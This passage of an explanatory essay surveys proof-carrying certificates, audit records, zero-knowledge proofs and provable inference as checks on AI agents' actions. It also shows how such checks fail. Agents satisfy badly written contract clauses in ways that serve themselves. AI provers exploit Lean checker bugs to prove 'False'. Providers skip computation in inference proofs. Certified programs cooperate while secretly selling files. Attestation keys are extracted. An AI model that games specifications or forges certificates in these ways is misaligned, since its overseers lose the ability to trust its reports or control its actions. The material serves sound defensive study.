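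Even perfectly accurate models wouldn't fix a badly written contract. The printed version of the travel contract has several gaps:

- The goal requires some hotel on each night but doesn't mention a place, so three hotels in three different countries would satisfy it.
- The refund covers only the escrow. If the agent books €1,900 of nonrefundable rooms and the consulate then refuses the visa, the family recovers €300 and loses €1,900.
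- Nothing rewards a low price. An agency that earns commissions could choose hotels with a rating of exactly 7 at €660 per night, for a total of €1,980.

These gaps matter more when the agent is capable and has its own interests, because it will look for the way to satisfy the clauses that benefits it most. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to draft contracts, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but would disappoint the client. If the family were shown a trip to three different countries before signing, it would probably notice the missing condition.

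A hotel could also manipulate the expert's ratings by writing its description to score well with the AI model that the contract names.

### No measurements yet

Ciliberto and colleagues have formalized their definitions and proofs in Lean, but they report no experiments with working agents. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proof scripts. They give no figures for how long agents need to find proofs, how often requests expire before agents find them, how much useful work agents complete, or how the overhead compares with that of other safeguards.

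They propose that an evaluation count completed tasks as well as violations and rejected calls, because an Airlock that rejected every call would never break a clause. The evaluation should also include outcomes that satisfy the contract but not the client.

For contracts like the travel example, finding proofs probably won't be the main obstacle, since the proofs are short calculations and machine provers can now do far harder ones. Building accurate models may take more work, because somebody has to find out everything a booking service or payment provider might do. Ciliberto and colleagues want to avoid repeating that work for every contract by using reusable *capability modules*. A payment module, for example, would contain the payment tool, its model, and proofs that the ledger covers every payment, and many contracts with different budgets could use it.

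When modules are combined, each one has to allow for what the others do. For example, a hotel may charge an earlier card while the agent is making a new booking, so the payment module's model has to allow for charges that arrive while the payment tool is idle. If each module does this, the existing proofs still apply to every combination. Developers then have to build each module only once, but the parties have to prepare each new contract and the agent has to produce a proof at each call.

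So far, the theory covers one acting agent under one contract. The family's agent signs the travel contract, but only the agency's agent acts under it. More agents would be a problem. Suppose two agents, each in its own Airlock, share a budget of €2,000. Each could see an empty ledger and ask to spend €1,100. To be accurate, the model behind one agent's proof would have to include whatever the other might spend in the meantime. That could be the whole €2,000, and then neither agent could prove that any booking was safe. Giving each agent a budget of €1,000 would solve this case but would reduce flexibility. Ciliberto and colleagues leave shared resources and subcontracts to a second paper.

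### Certificates from the runtime

Other recent proposals also attach certificates or proofs to an agent's actions, but these terms don't always mean the same thing. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check actions against conditions people have written for each tool. For instance, before an agent deletes a file, the system might check that the file is in the permitted folder, belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old. It then deletes the file, checks a second condition on the result, and issues a Lean certificate that both conditions held.

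The agent doesn't have to find a proof, because the conditions are simple enough for the system to evaluate. This takes less work than an obligation covering every possible outcome, but it gives less protection. If the second condition fails, the action has already happened, and it is too late to prevent a file from being deleted or a passport from being sent.

Unlike Ciliberto and colleagues, Koomullil tested the approach. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5, managed files in a sandbox with nine tools. Koomullil first tried to mislead it with malicious instructions, but it refused more than 95% of them. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into its runs. The Lean-based check blocked 12 of the 18 (67%), and a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5 (28%). Neither blocked any of six legitimate actions that changed files. With so few cases, the true block rate for the Lean-based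 check could plausibly be between 44% and 89%.

Koomullil had set a target of 95%, so the check failed by that standard. Five of the six unblocked actions were deletions within a permitted maximum of five, and the check correctly stopped the sixth deletion. The other unblocked action moved a recently changed file, and the conditions for moving didn't include a file's age. All six actions therefore met the conditions in force for their tools, although Koomullil had labeled them unsafe. A system that demanded a formal proof for each action would have let the same six through if it had used the same conditions.

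Koomullil also lists the assumptions behind each certificate and separates those that mathematics might eventually remove from those it can't. The second group includes an expert's hotel rating and the assumption that a language model has correctly judged whether a document supports a claim.

One could also verify the program that checks the actions. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, with Lean proofs about parts of that decision. Again, the agent doesn't have to prove anything. The proofs don't cover hidden effects of the tools or whether a tool does what its developer declared. They also give no protection if the surrounding software records a rejection but runs the call anyway.

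### When "proof" means a record

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, uses "proof" in the sense that an auditor might. What accompanies an action is a structured record of who requested it, which policy applied, what the agent assumed, who approved it and how it turned out. The system builds this record in five stages:

1. It decides whether to allow the action, block it, simulate it first or ask a person.
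2. It opens a record for the action.
3. It notes what the agent was assuming.
4. It waits for approval if the policy requires one.
5. It records the result.

The record also shows whether data went to a public destination and whether the agent used a company account or a personal one. These details are useful in an investigation, but even a complete record does not rule out harmful actions in advance. With some software, the system can only observe an action after it has taken place. Wang labels these cases clearly so that nobody mistakes them for actions that the system could have stopped.

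Wang tested the system on 96 runs, made by replaying 24 scenarios in four kinds of software. It chose the intended response every time, compared with 58% for a set of fixed rules. The perfect score is hard to interpret because Wang withheld the scenarios and the exact thresholds, and the test was developed alongside the system. The completeness of the records is probably more informative. They contained only about 52% of the receipts that the software should have supplied, mainly because some kinds of software provide little information about what they do.

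| Proposal | What accompanies an action | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | A formal proof from the agent, which the Airlock checks beforehand | Every outcome in the tool's model satisfies the clauses |
| Koomullil | A Lean certificate from the system that runs the action | The stated conditions held before and after this action |
| Wang | A record of decisions, approvals and results | Who allowed the action, and on what basis |

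Formal proofs and records help with different problems. If the agent tries to send the passport to a stranger, the family wants the Airlock to refuse, because even a thorough record wouldn't undo the disclosure. But if a hotel cancels a confirmed room, the proof behind the booking doesn't show who is at fault, so the family needs a record of what the hotel promised. The Airlock therefore logs its readings and every accepted request with its proof. Both parties can read the log, and entries can't be changed or deleted.

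## Cryptographic certificates for hidden code

In every case so far, the recipient can read what the proof is about, whether that is a packet filter, the rules of an auction or a model of what a booking tool can do. Many owners would refuse to reveal that much. A buyer's agent may contain the highest price its owner would pay, and a developer may not want competitors to see code that took years to write.

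Cryptography can avoid this problem. A *succinct proof* shows that a computation gave a certain result, and checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. A *zero-knowledge proof* reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true. A certificate with both properties can convince a recipient of a fact about a program or number that the recipient never sees.

### Turning a rule into arithmetic

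Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching such certificates to the actions of AI agents. The author of a policy writes it as a statement in formal logic. A compiler then translates the statement into arithmetic, where 0 means true and any positive number means false:

| Logic | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- |
| x = y | (x − y)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
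| P or Q | P × Q |
| P is true of every row in a table | The sum of P over all rows |

Squares are never negative, so a sum is 0 only if every part is 0. Suppose an agent may pay only supplier 3 or supplier 5, and the amount a must be $20 times the quantity q. For a payment to supplier s, the rule becomes:

> (s − 3)² × (s − 5)² + (a − 20q)²

Paying supplier 5 $80 for 4 units gives 0. Paying supplier 4 the same amount gives 1, and so does paying supplier 5 $81.

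A longer computation needs a table. Gabbay's example is raising a number to a power by repeated multiplication, and this is the evidence that 2² = 4:

| Row | Base | Exponent | Result | Row it builds on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | (not used) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A row is valid if its exponent is 0 and its result is 1. Otherwise, the table must also contain a row with the same base and an exponent lower by 1, and the new row's result must be the base times that row's result. A table with only row 3 would fail, even though 2² is 4, because it lacks the row for 2¹. The table therefore has to contain the whole calculation as well as the answer. A table like this can record any finite run of a program, although it may be enormous.

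With each action, the agent sends a certificate that identifies the policy, the compiler version, the action, the public data and the settings of the proof system, followed by the proof. The recipient rejects the action if the proof fails. As with the Airlock, the agent can work in any way, but here it can also keep some of the data behind the action secret.

The proof shows only that some hidden data satisfies the policy, so the agent could make the data up. For example, if the policy requires a bank balance that covers the payment, the agent could enter a large balance. To prevent this, the policy can require a balance signed by the bank, and the proof must then also show that the signature is valid. The recipient learns that the bank vouched for a sufficient balance, but not how large it is.

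Gabbay names two existing proof systems, Zinc and Halo2, that could produce the proofs, but reports no working implementation or measurements and lists benchmarks as future work.

### A hidden bid below a public limit

Bidders in a second-price auction can hide their bids until the deadline has passed, so that a dishonest house can't add a fictitious bid just below the highest one. But suppose each bidder has paid a deposit of $100, and the house wants to be sure that no hidden bid exceeds it. An agent that bids $80 could proceed as follows:

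1. The agent and the house fix the rule, which is that the bid b is a whole number from 0 to 100.
2. The agent turns the rule into equations. It writes b with seven binary digits, and does the same for the unused part of the deposit, 100 − b. Each digit t must satisfy t × (t − 1) = 0, which allows only 0 and 1. Two more equations make the digits add up to b and to 100 − b. Here 80 is 1010000 and 20 is 0010100. A bid of 120 would leave −20, which no seven binary digits can represent.
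3. The agent commits to its bid by publishing a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of the bid and a long random number. Without the random number, the house could hash all 101 possible bids and see which one matches. The agent also adds equations for the hash calculation, so that the b in step 2 has to be the bid behind the fingerprint.
4. The agent produces a proof that it knows values that satisfy all the equations.
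5. The house verifies the proof using only the rule and the fingerprint. It learns that the bid is between 0 and 100, and nothing else.

After the deadline, the agent reveals the bid and the random number, and the house recomputes the hash. The agent can't switch to a different bid, because nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash.

Step 2 can fail because most proof systems use remainders after division by a fixed prime number instead of ordinary whole numbers. If the prime were 101, −20 would count as 81, which fits into seven binary digits, so a bid of $120 would pass. With a prime of about 2.1 billion, −20 counts as a number far too large for seven binary digits. But a language model's calculations can also reach such sizes, so Solberg (2026) had to prove a bound on every intermediate quantity in *Sable*, a system for proving what a language model computed.

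### How a short proof covers a long computation

The recipient can't read a table with billions of entries, and a spot check would probably miss a single false one. Even if one entry in 1,000 is false, checking 20 random entries finds a false one only 2% of the time.

The solution is to encode the table so that an error spreads. For example, exactly one polynomial of degree 2 or less passes through the power table's results 1, 2, 4 at positions 1, 2 and 3, and it continues with 7, 11, 16. If somebody changes the 4 to a 5, the polynomial continues with 10, 17, 26. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two positions, so the change affects almost every value. Proof systems encode the equations in a similar way, so a table that violates even one equation makes much of the encoding inconsistent. If half of the positions are inconsistent, 20 random samples miss the problem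 about once in a million tries.

*Enforcing Language Semantics Using Proof-Carrying Data* (Chong, Tromer and Vaughan, 2014) explains how to make such a proof short. The producer hashes the entire encoding into a fingerprint, and the fingerprint determines which positions to sample. The proof consists of the fingerprint, the samples and evidence that the samples come from the encoding that was hashed. The producer can't tailor the encoding to the samples, because any change to the encoding changes the fingerprint and therefore the positions.

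A cheating producer can, however, keep making harmless changes and computing new fingerprints until the new positions miss the errors. At odds of one in a million, this takes about a million attempts, which is easy for a computer. Real systems make success much less likely. Solberg calculates a cheater's chance of success as 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt for Sable, so a cheater would need around 10³¹ attempts.

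This guarantee is called *computational soundness*. Chong and colleagues explain that convincing proofs of false statements may exist, but no efficient algorithm can find one except with negligible probability. In a sound logical system, no such proofs exist.

The samples also reveal a little of the hidden data. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a model's secret parameters would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A zero-knowledge system mixes random numbers into the encoding, so someone who doesn't know the secret could produce samples that look the same.

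### Proofs that travel along a chain

The data in a proof often comes from somebody else, who may have received part of it from a third party. *Proof-carrying data* extends the method to such chains by attaching to each message a proof that the message and its entire history follow an agreed rule.

Chong and colleagues use chess puzzles as an example. A puzzle consists of a position and a number n, and it is solvable if White can win within n moves when Black cooperates. Solving a puzzle can be hard, but the sender can easily make a solvable one by starting from a position in which White has already won and taking back legal moves one at a time. The proof shows that the sender made the puzzle this way, so the recipient knows that a solution exists without searching for it or seeing it.

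Now suppose Alice sends a puzzle to Bob, who takes back two more moves and sends the result to Carol. Bob's certificate has to show that his two moves were legal and that he holds a valid certificate for Alice's puzzle. To show the second part, he treats checking Alice's certificate as one more computation and proves that it succeeded. Carol checks only Bob's certificate, and her work would be about the same if the puzzle had passed through a hundred people.

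The same method could enforce a budget when one agent hires another. Suppose a travel agent with a €2,000 budget spends €900 and gives a visa specialist the remaining €1,100 as a spending limit. The specialist spends €150, and its certificate proves to the family that this chain of payments stayed within €2,000, without revealing the individual prices. But the travel agent could give the same €1,100 limit to two specialists. Each chain would be valid because a message's history doesn't include what the sender told anyone else. Total spending could then reach €3,100, so the family would still need a shared ledger.

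In 2014 Chong and colleagues considered their system impractical for nontrivial programs because producing the proofs would slow a computation by several orders of magnitude. Proving that one has checked another proof now takes much less computation, though still a nontrivial amount. Checking a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 4.2 million hash operations. Solberg built the part of the system that proves hash operations, and at 2.8 microseconds each, proving all of them would take about 12 seconds. The other parts needed to prove that a proof was checked have not been built yet.

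### What it costs to prove a language model's reply

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model can't tell whether the provider used the advertised model or a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a remedy in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it.

Generating these proofs is very slow on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens on 32 processor threads took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. Systems that use graphics processors (GPUs) are much faster. The figures below for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), those for Sable from Solberg, and those for FlashProve from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*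 (2026).

| System and model | Parameters | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 1,024 | About 9 s per request, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 s |

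FlashProve also needs 39 minutes to commit to the model, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Its proofs hide the model's parameters.

The proofs differ in what they cover. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard.

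Both systems also prove the computations of a stand-in for the usual model. Computers normally round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. With four-digit rounding, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 1,000 when added from left to right, but 1,001 when the two small numbers are added first. A proof needs an exact function, so Solberg replaced the model's arithmetic with whole numbers. The new model picks the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falls only from 83.2% to 81.8%. A provider has to serve the whole-number version for the proofs to apply to its replies.

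*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the stand-in by checking random samples of the ordinary model's computation, with an allowance for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% means that a proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song chose limits that are reasonable for catching providers that save money by substituting a cheaper model. They are of little use for a promise to cooperate, since changing a single word can turn "cooperate" into "defect".

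The provider does most of the extra work. With FlashProve, it would need about 72 GPUs for proving for every GPU that serves customers, and about 94 at the heaviest load. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to compute as the reply. For a 4,096-token request, the proof costs 6.4 cents, which implies that the reply costs around 0.14 cents. The customer has to download the proof and spend some seconds checking it. If an agent's job took 100 such requests, the proofs would cost $6.40 and fill about 14 GB, and checking them on one processor core would take half an hour.

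Customers could reduce the computation required by asking for proofs of only some replies. Suppose the provider commits to every reply, and the customer then picks 1 in 50 at random to be proved. This roughly doubles the provider's computation, whereas proving every reply would multiply it by about 50. If the provider cheated on 100 out of 1,000 replies, the 20 proofs would have about an 88% chance of exposing it. That is enough to discourage routine cheating, but a customer who depends on one decisive reply needs a proof of that reply.

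### One reply and every reply

An inference proof shows that a committed program produced a given output from a given input. A program that cooperates today and defects in every later game can therefore supply a valid proof of today's move. An auditor can test a committed model and then use inference proofs to confirm that customers are getting replies from the same model, but the audit covers only the inputs the auditor tried.

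A promise to cooperate in every case needs a formal proof about the program, like the certificates that CheckBot sends. The producer can keep both the program and that proof secret by proving that a checker accepted them. Chong and colleagues suggest this for access requests. Instead of showing a guard the proof that it may enter, a requester shows that an honest run of the checker approved such a proof. For a hidden agent, the steps would be:

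1. The producer publishes a fingerprint of the program.
2. In private, it finds a formal proof that the program meets a public specification.
3. It runs the checker on the program and the formal proof, and turns this run into equations.
4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a program with this fingerprint and a formal proof about it that the checker accepts.

The proof system must ensure that the producer knows a well-behaved program with the given fingerprint, a property called *knowledge soundness*. A proof that such a program merely exists would be worthless. Fingerprints are much shorter than programs, so many texts share each one, and a treacherous program almost certainly has the same fingerprint as some well-behaved one. Song also requires knowledge soundness for inference proofs.

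DupocBot could not use a fingerprint, because it needs its opponent's code to search for a proof. CheckBot's owner, however, could change the check to accept a fingerprint and a zero-knowledge proof instead of the code and the formal proof. Each program would still be committed to cooperating with every opponent that passes the check.

For a short gate in front of a large agent, the extra work might be modest. The formal proof about the gate takes only a few lines. The producer also has to prove the hash of the whole program, and a million lines of code might take up 50 MB. At Solberg's speed for hash operations, which cover 64 bytes each, proving the hash would take a little over 2 seconds. A long formal proof would take much more computing. If checking it normally took 10 minutes and proving the check took 10,000 times as long, the producer would need 69 days of computing. It would have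 to do this only once per version of the program, and could divide the work among many machines.

The recipient also has to know that the committed program makes the actual moves. A referee could hold both moves until each has a proof that the committed program produced it, and cancel the game if either proof is missing. The referee wouldn't have to see any code. So a hidden agent needs one certificate for its general promise, which takes a lot of computation, and another for every move, which takes less.

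None of this helps with a promise that nobody can prove in the open, such as one to negotiate in good faith.

### The weaknesses that AI laboratories reported in December 2026

Since these certificates are only computationally sound, a mathematical discovery could make them forgeable. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027.

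The consequences for certificates depend on which mathematics has the weakness. Many proof systems rely on *elliptic curves*, where it is easy to multiply a point by a secret number but, as far as anyone has publicly shown, infeasible to recover the number. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses proofs of this type to cover samples of the computation in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The proofs' public settings contain points multiplied by a secret number that everyone is supposed to have deleted. Anyone who could recover that number could write proofs of false statements that even an error-free checker would accept. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies did not disclose whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves. A cautious recipient should therefore not rely on these proofs for a large or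 lasting commitment, although it would be wrong to conclude that they are broken.

Sable and FlashProve use hash functions instead. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards builds digital signatures entirely from hash functions, which is somewhat reassuring. But the two proof systems use different hash functions from the NIST standard, and they need the output to behave as if it were random, which is a stronger property than signatures need. So the statement doesn't establish that the two systems are secure, though it gives no reason to distrust them.

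Proofs that rely on safer mathematics are currently larger. A zkLLM proof, which relies on elliptic curves, takes up 183 kB, compared with 18.8 MB for FlashProve and 135 MiB for Sable, although the models and requests differ.

A formal proof that the recipient checks directly, such as CheckBot's, doesn't depend on any of this. Gabbay's certificates for hidden code identify the proof system and its settings, so recipients can stop accepting one kind of certificate without changing the policy. A producer that has kept its hidden data can prove the same statement again with another system.

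## How a false certificate can be accepted

Formal proofs that need no cryptography can still mislead. Cedilla Systems' SpecialJ compiler translated Java programs into machine code and attached safety proofs. One of the rules these proofs could use was false. In *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, League (2002) called this a major security hole that had gone undetected for more than three years.

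### A rule that let programs write anywhere

The rule concerned method calls. In Java, each class of objects can have its own version of a method such as toString, which describes an object in text. In machine code, an object is a block of memory that contains the address of a table of its methods. Calling toString on an object x takes three steps:

1. Read the table's address from x.
2. Read the address of toString from the table.
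3. Call toString and pass it x.

The false rule allowed a program to take the method from x but pass it another object, y. In League's example, x contains the address of a list of bytes, and its toString method writes the number 42 into that list. y contains an ordinary integer in the same position. If the integer is 5,000, toString treats it as an address and writes 42 to memory near address 5,000. An attacker who picks the integer can therefore overwrite almost anything, even though the program is certified as memory-safe. The checker would have been working correctly when it accepted the certificate, because each step of the proof followed a published rule.

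League (2003) states in *Typed compilation of objects* that the object passed to the method must belong to exactly the same class as the object that supplied the method. The rule missed this requirement. League's system enforces it with types. When a program looks inside x, the system gives x's exact class a temporary name, and x's toString accepts only objects of the class with that name. The class of y gets a different name, so the checker rejects the call. The checking happens before the program runs and doesn't slow it down.

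### Proving the rules instead of trusting them

Correcting one rule is little evidence that the others are sound. Wu (2005) reports in *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that a group at Princeton routinely found bugs of this kind while refining its own rules.

The Princeton group made the producer prove the rules too. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001), the recipient trusts only a standard logic, a few axioms of arithmetic, a description of the processor and a safety policy. The description defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory. A load instruction has a next state only if its address is readable, and a program is safe if it never reaches a state that has no next state.

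This resembles the imaginary Alpha processor that Necula and Lee used in 1996. But in their system the recipient also had to trust the program that computed what the producer must prove, and in Cedilla's system that program had grown to 23,000 lines of C. Appel removes the need for this program by stating safety directly in the logic.

A producer may still use typing rules, but each is now a lemma that needs its own proof. SpecialJ's rule would become the claim "if x and y are objects, it is safe to call x's toString on y". League's example is a counterexample to this claim, so the claim has no proof in a sound logic.

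*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a checker that reduces the trusted base to under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for SpecialJ. The paper cites a finding that early Java browsers averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ's trusted base would contain 12 such bugs and the new checker's about one. The rate may not apply to proof checkers, but the difference in size is large enough to matter anyway.

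Of the 2,700 lines, 1,865 specify what "safe" means, and the rest are the program that checks proofs. The specification includes 1,465 lines that describe the Sparc processor's instructions, and an error in any of them could change what the theorem means.

The drawback is that a naive proof would take up about 420 times as much space as the machine code, Wu estimates. The Princeton system avoids this by checking the proofs of its roughly 1,000 typing rules once, then running the rules as a simple program on each piece of code. Wu's prototype handled a core version of the language ML, without exceptions or text strings, and its soundness proof was nearly complete.

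### Bugs in the checker

A checker with correct rules can still accept a false certificate if it applies them wrongly. *Keel* reports 13 bugs in the Linux proof checker BCF. Some of BCF's algebraic rules were false. For some steps, it read the premises but accepted whatever conclusion the certificate gave. Even the legitimate 33-step proof about the 800-byte buffer contained one step that BCF didn't check. Other bugs let the checker access memory outside its own data.

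The researchers used these bugs to forge certificates that BCF accepted. An attacker could have done the same to load an unsafe program into the kernel. The replacement checker, which has been proved correct, rejects the forgeries. It accepts every certificate in the test collection that BCF accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF had rejected, and is 1.3 times as fast overall.

A verified checker still has a trusted base. For *Keel*, this includes the old Linux verifier that writes the formulas, the description of the kernel functions that the checker calls, the program that prints the checker as C code, and the C compiler. It also includes Lean, which checked the proofs about the checker. In the summer of 2026, several people found that Lean could accept false proofs.

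| Version with the fix | What was wrong | Who found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.32.1 (July 22, 2026) | A bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.32.2 (July 28, 2026) | The kernel skipped type checks for some nested data types | Ramana Kumar |
| 4.34.0 | A function that extracts part of a text was faulty | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 |
| 4.34.0 | Three further soundness problems | OpenAI, through adversarial testing with AI |

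The first bug was the least serious in practice. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), to exploit it an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly fraudulent proofs.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the second bug could also be exploited against comparator. On July 25 Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False". The developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

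Any statement can be proved from "False", including "DefectBot cooperates with every opponent", so a recipient that relied on the faulty version could have accepted a certificate from DefectBot. People would notice a disproof of the Collatz conjecture at once, but they would have no reason to question a routine certificate saying that a purchasing agent will keep its promise.

Trail of Bits used a bug outside the kernel for its fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a recipient who had examined only the kernel would have missed it. On the last row, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that an OpenAI agent used one of the three problems to produce two different proofs of "False".

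AI finds bugs in proof checkers that people overlooked for years, and developers can then fix them. But for an AI prover under pressure to produce an accepted proof, exploiting a bug in the checker may be easier than proving a hard theorem. Recipients should keep old certificates and recheck them after each fix, although this is too late if they have already acted on a false one.

### Is a second checker enough?

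A recipient can run two checkers and accept a certificate only if both do. The benefit depends on how different the checkers are. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean, which its developers derived from the official kernel, probably shares some of that kernel's bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes a checker written independently in another language, Rust.

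Nanoda didn't have the bug that Kumar found, but it had a different one. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, though nanoda's developers had fixed their bug shortly before. Two checkers protect well against accidental errors, since the same accident is unlikely to defeat both. A determined forger can, with more work, find a bug in each and combine them. A second checker is still worth installing, because the recipient only has to install it once and the forger then needs two unfixed bugs at the same time.

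### Missing equations in zero-knowledge proofs

The software behind cryptographic certificates has a similar weakness. If the compiler that turns a program into equations omits an equation, hidden values that break the rule can still satisfy the remaining equations.

In the auction with hidden bids, if the compiler drops the equation for the unused part of the $100 deposit, a bid of $120 passes because 120 fits into seven binary digits. The cryptography still works, but it proves only that the bid is at most $127, not that the deposit covers it.

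*Lie to Me* (2026) presents a tool that looks for such gaps by replacing correct hidden values with false ones. If the system accepts the false values, an equation is missing or wrong. The tool found 13 bugs in four sets of software for writing zero-knowledge proofs, and seven of the bugs could let a false statement pass. One compiler omitted the equations for code that followed a return statement. In another system, no equation constrained the value that indicates whether a point on an elliptic curve is "infinite", so a cheating producer could set it at will. By August 2026 the developers had fixed six of the seven.

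Eight of the 13 bugs made the software reject valid proofs or fail to produce them, and two of these also let false statements pass. Failing to produce a proof, or having a valid one rejected, can also harm an agent with a deadline, but it doesn't deceive the recipient.

### Cooperating while doing harm

Now suppose that the rules, the checker and the compiler are all correct. A valid certificate may still say too little.

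Tennenholtz's programmers play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means opening some disk space to the other player. Suppose B's program does the following:

1. Receive the opponent's code and certificate.
2. If ChecksOut accepts them, output "cooperate". Otherwise, output "defect".
3. Copy any files that the opponent stores on the open disk, and sell them.

The specification mentions only the output. Step 3 comes after the output and doesn't change it, so CheckBot's short proof works for this program as well. A accepts the certificate and cooperates. If selling the files earns B's owner 2 and costs A's owner 4, the payoffs are:

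| What happens | A's owner | B's owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| A cooperates and B defects | −1 | 3 |
| A cooperates, and B "cooperates" but sells A's files | −2 | 4 |
| Both "cooperate" and sell each other's files | 0 | 0 |

A certified cooperator has done more damage than a defector. If both owners use the trick, they get the same payoffs as if both had defected, even though both certificates are true.

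It is safer to list what the program may do and forbid the rest than to add a clause against selling files, because B's owner could still delete the files or hold them for ransom. Appel's processor description follows this approach by making any instruction it doesn't describe illegal. This rule may inconvenience the producer, but it can't make an unsafe program pass.

Such a list is harder to write for the disk. B has to read A's files to return them when A asks, so the specification must restrict where the data goes after B reads it. Even then, the specification covers only the channels in the model, and B might reveal the contents through another channel, such as the timing of its messages.

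### Specifications that forbid nothing

Some specifications contain errors that a quick reading won't reveal. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes tools that search for such errors in Lean. Subtraction can cause them, for example, because Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

Subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean, which could make a budget clause useless. Suppose a contract requires 2,000 minus the amount spent to be at least 0. If an agent spends €2,600, Lean calculates 2,000 − 2,600 = 0, and the clause is satisfied. The agent can therefore prove that it stays within the budget whatever it spends. Writing the clause as "the amount spent is at most 2,000" avoids the problem.

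These errors are common even in benchmarks for AI provers. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 161 specifications for verified programs and found flaws in 81.

One safeguard is to have another person or AI model write a second specification and then prove that the two are equivalent, but this is useful evidence only if both writers didn't make the same mistake. The study tested this with several models. In seven cases, the checker accepted a proof of equivalence even though the original specification was flawed. Three of the new specifications repeated the original's mistake, and two reused a faulty definition from it. In the other two cases, no program could satisfy either specification for some inputs, so the proof of equivalence was meaningless.

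The parties can also test a specification against behavior it should forbid. Before signing the travel contract, the family could ask for a proof that spending €2,600 violates the budget clause. The faulty subtraction makes that proof impossible, and the failed attempt would probably reveal the mistake. The same test would help with the disk only if someone thought of the possibility of selling the files.

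### Is this the program that runs?

A certificate covers only a program's text, so the owner could send the other side a certified program and run a different one. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* makes the general point that a safety proof is about a model of execution. The proof applies to a deployed system only if the system can't do anything the model can't, which has to be established by observation.

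Remote attestation provides some of the evidence. Suppose B's certified program has a known fingerprint, and A wants to know whether B's computer is running it:

1. A sends the computer a fresh random number.
2. The computer's processor calculates the fingerprint of the program that it loaded into a protected area of memory.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that is supposed to stay inside the chip.
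4. A verifies that the chip's manufacturer vouches for the key, and that the fingerprint matches the certified program.

The random number prevents B's owner from replaying an old report. If everything matches, A knows that a genuine chip loaded this program. The report doesn't show that the program is well behaved, so A still needs the formal proof. It also doesn't show that the program is still intact, because an attacker might have taken it over through a bug after it started.

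Anyone who extracts the secret key can sign a report about a program that isn't running. In 2018, researchers extracted keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow, which exploited the way the processors work ahead on instructions. In 2025, another attack, TEE.fail, recovered keys by recording the traffic between a processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, but in an agreement between two agents, the person with that access is often the owner whom the other side distrusts. Running both programs on a third party's machine is therefore better, provided that neither owner can bribe the third party.

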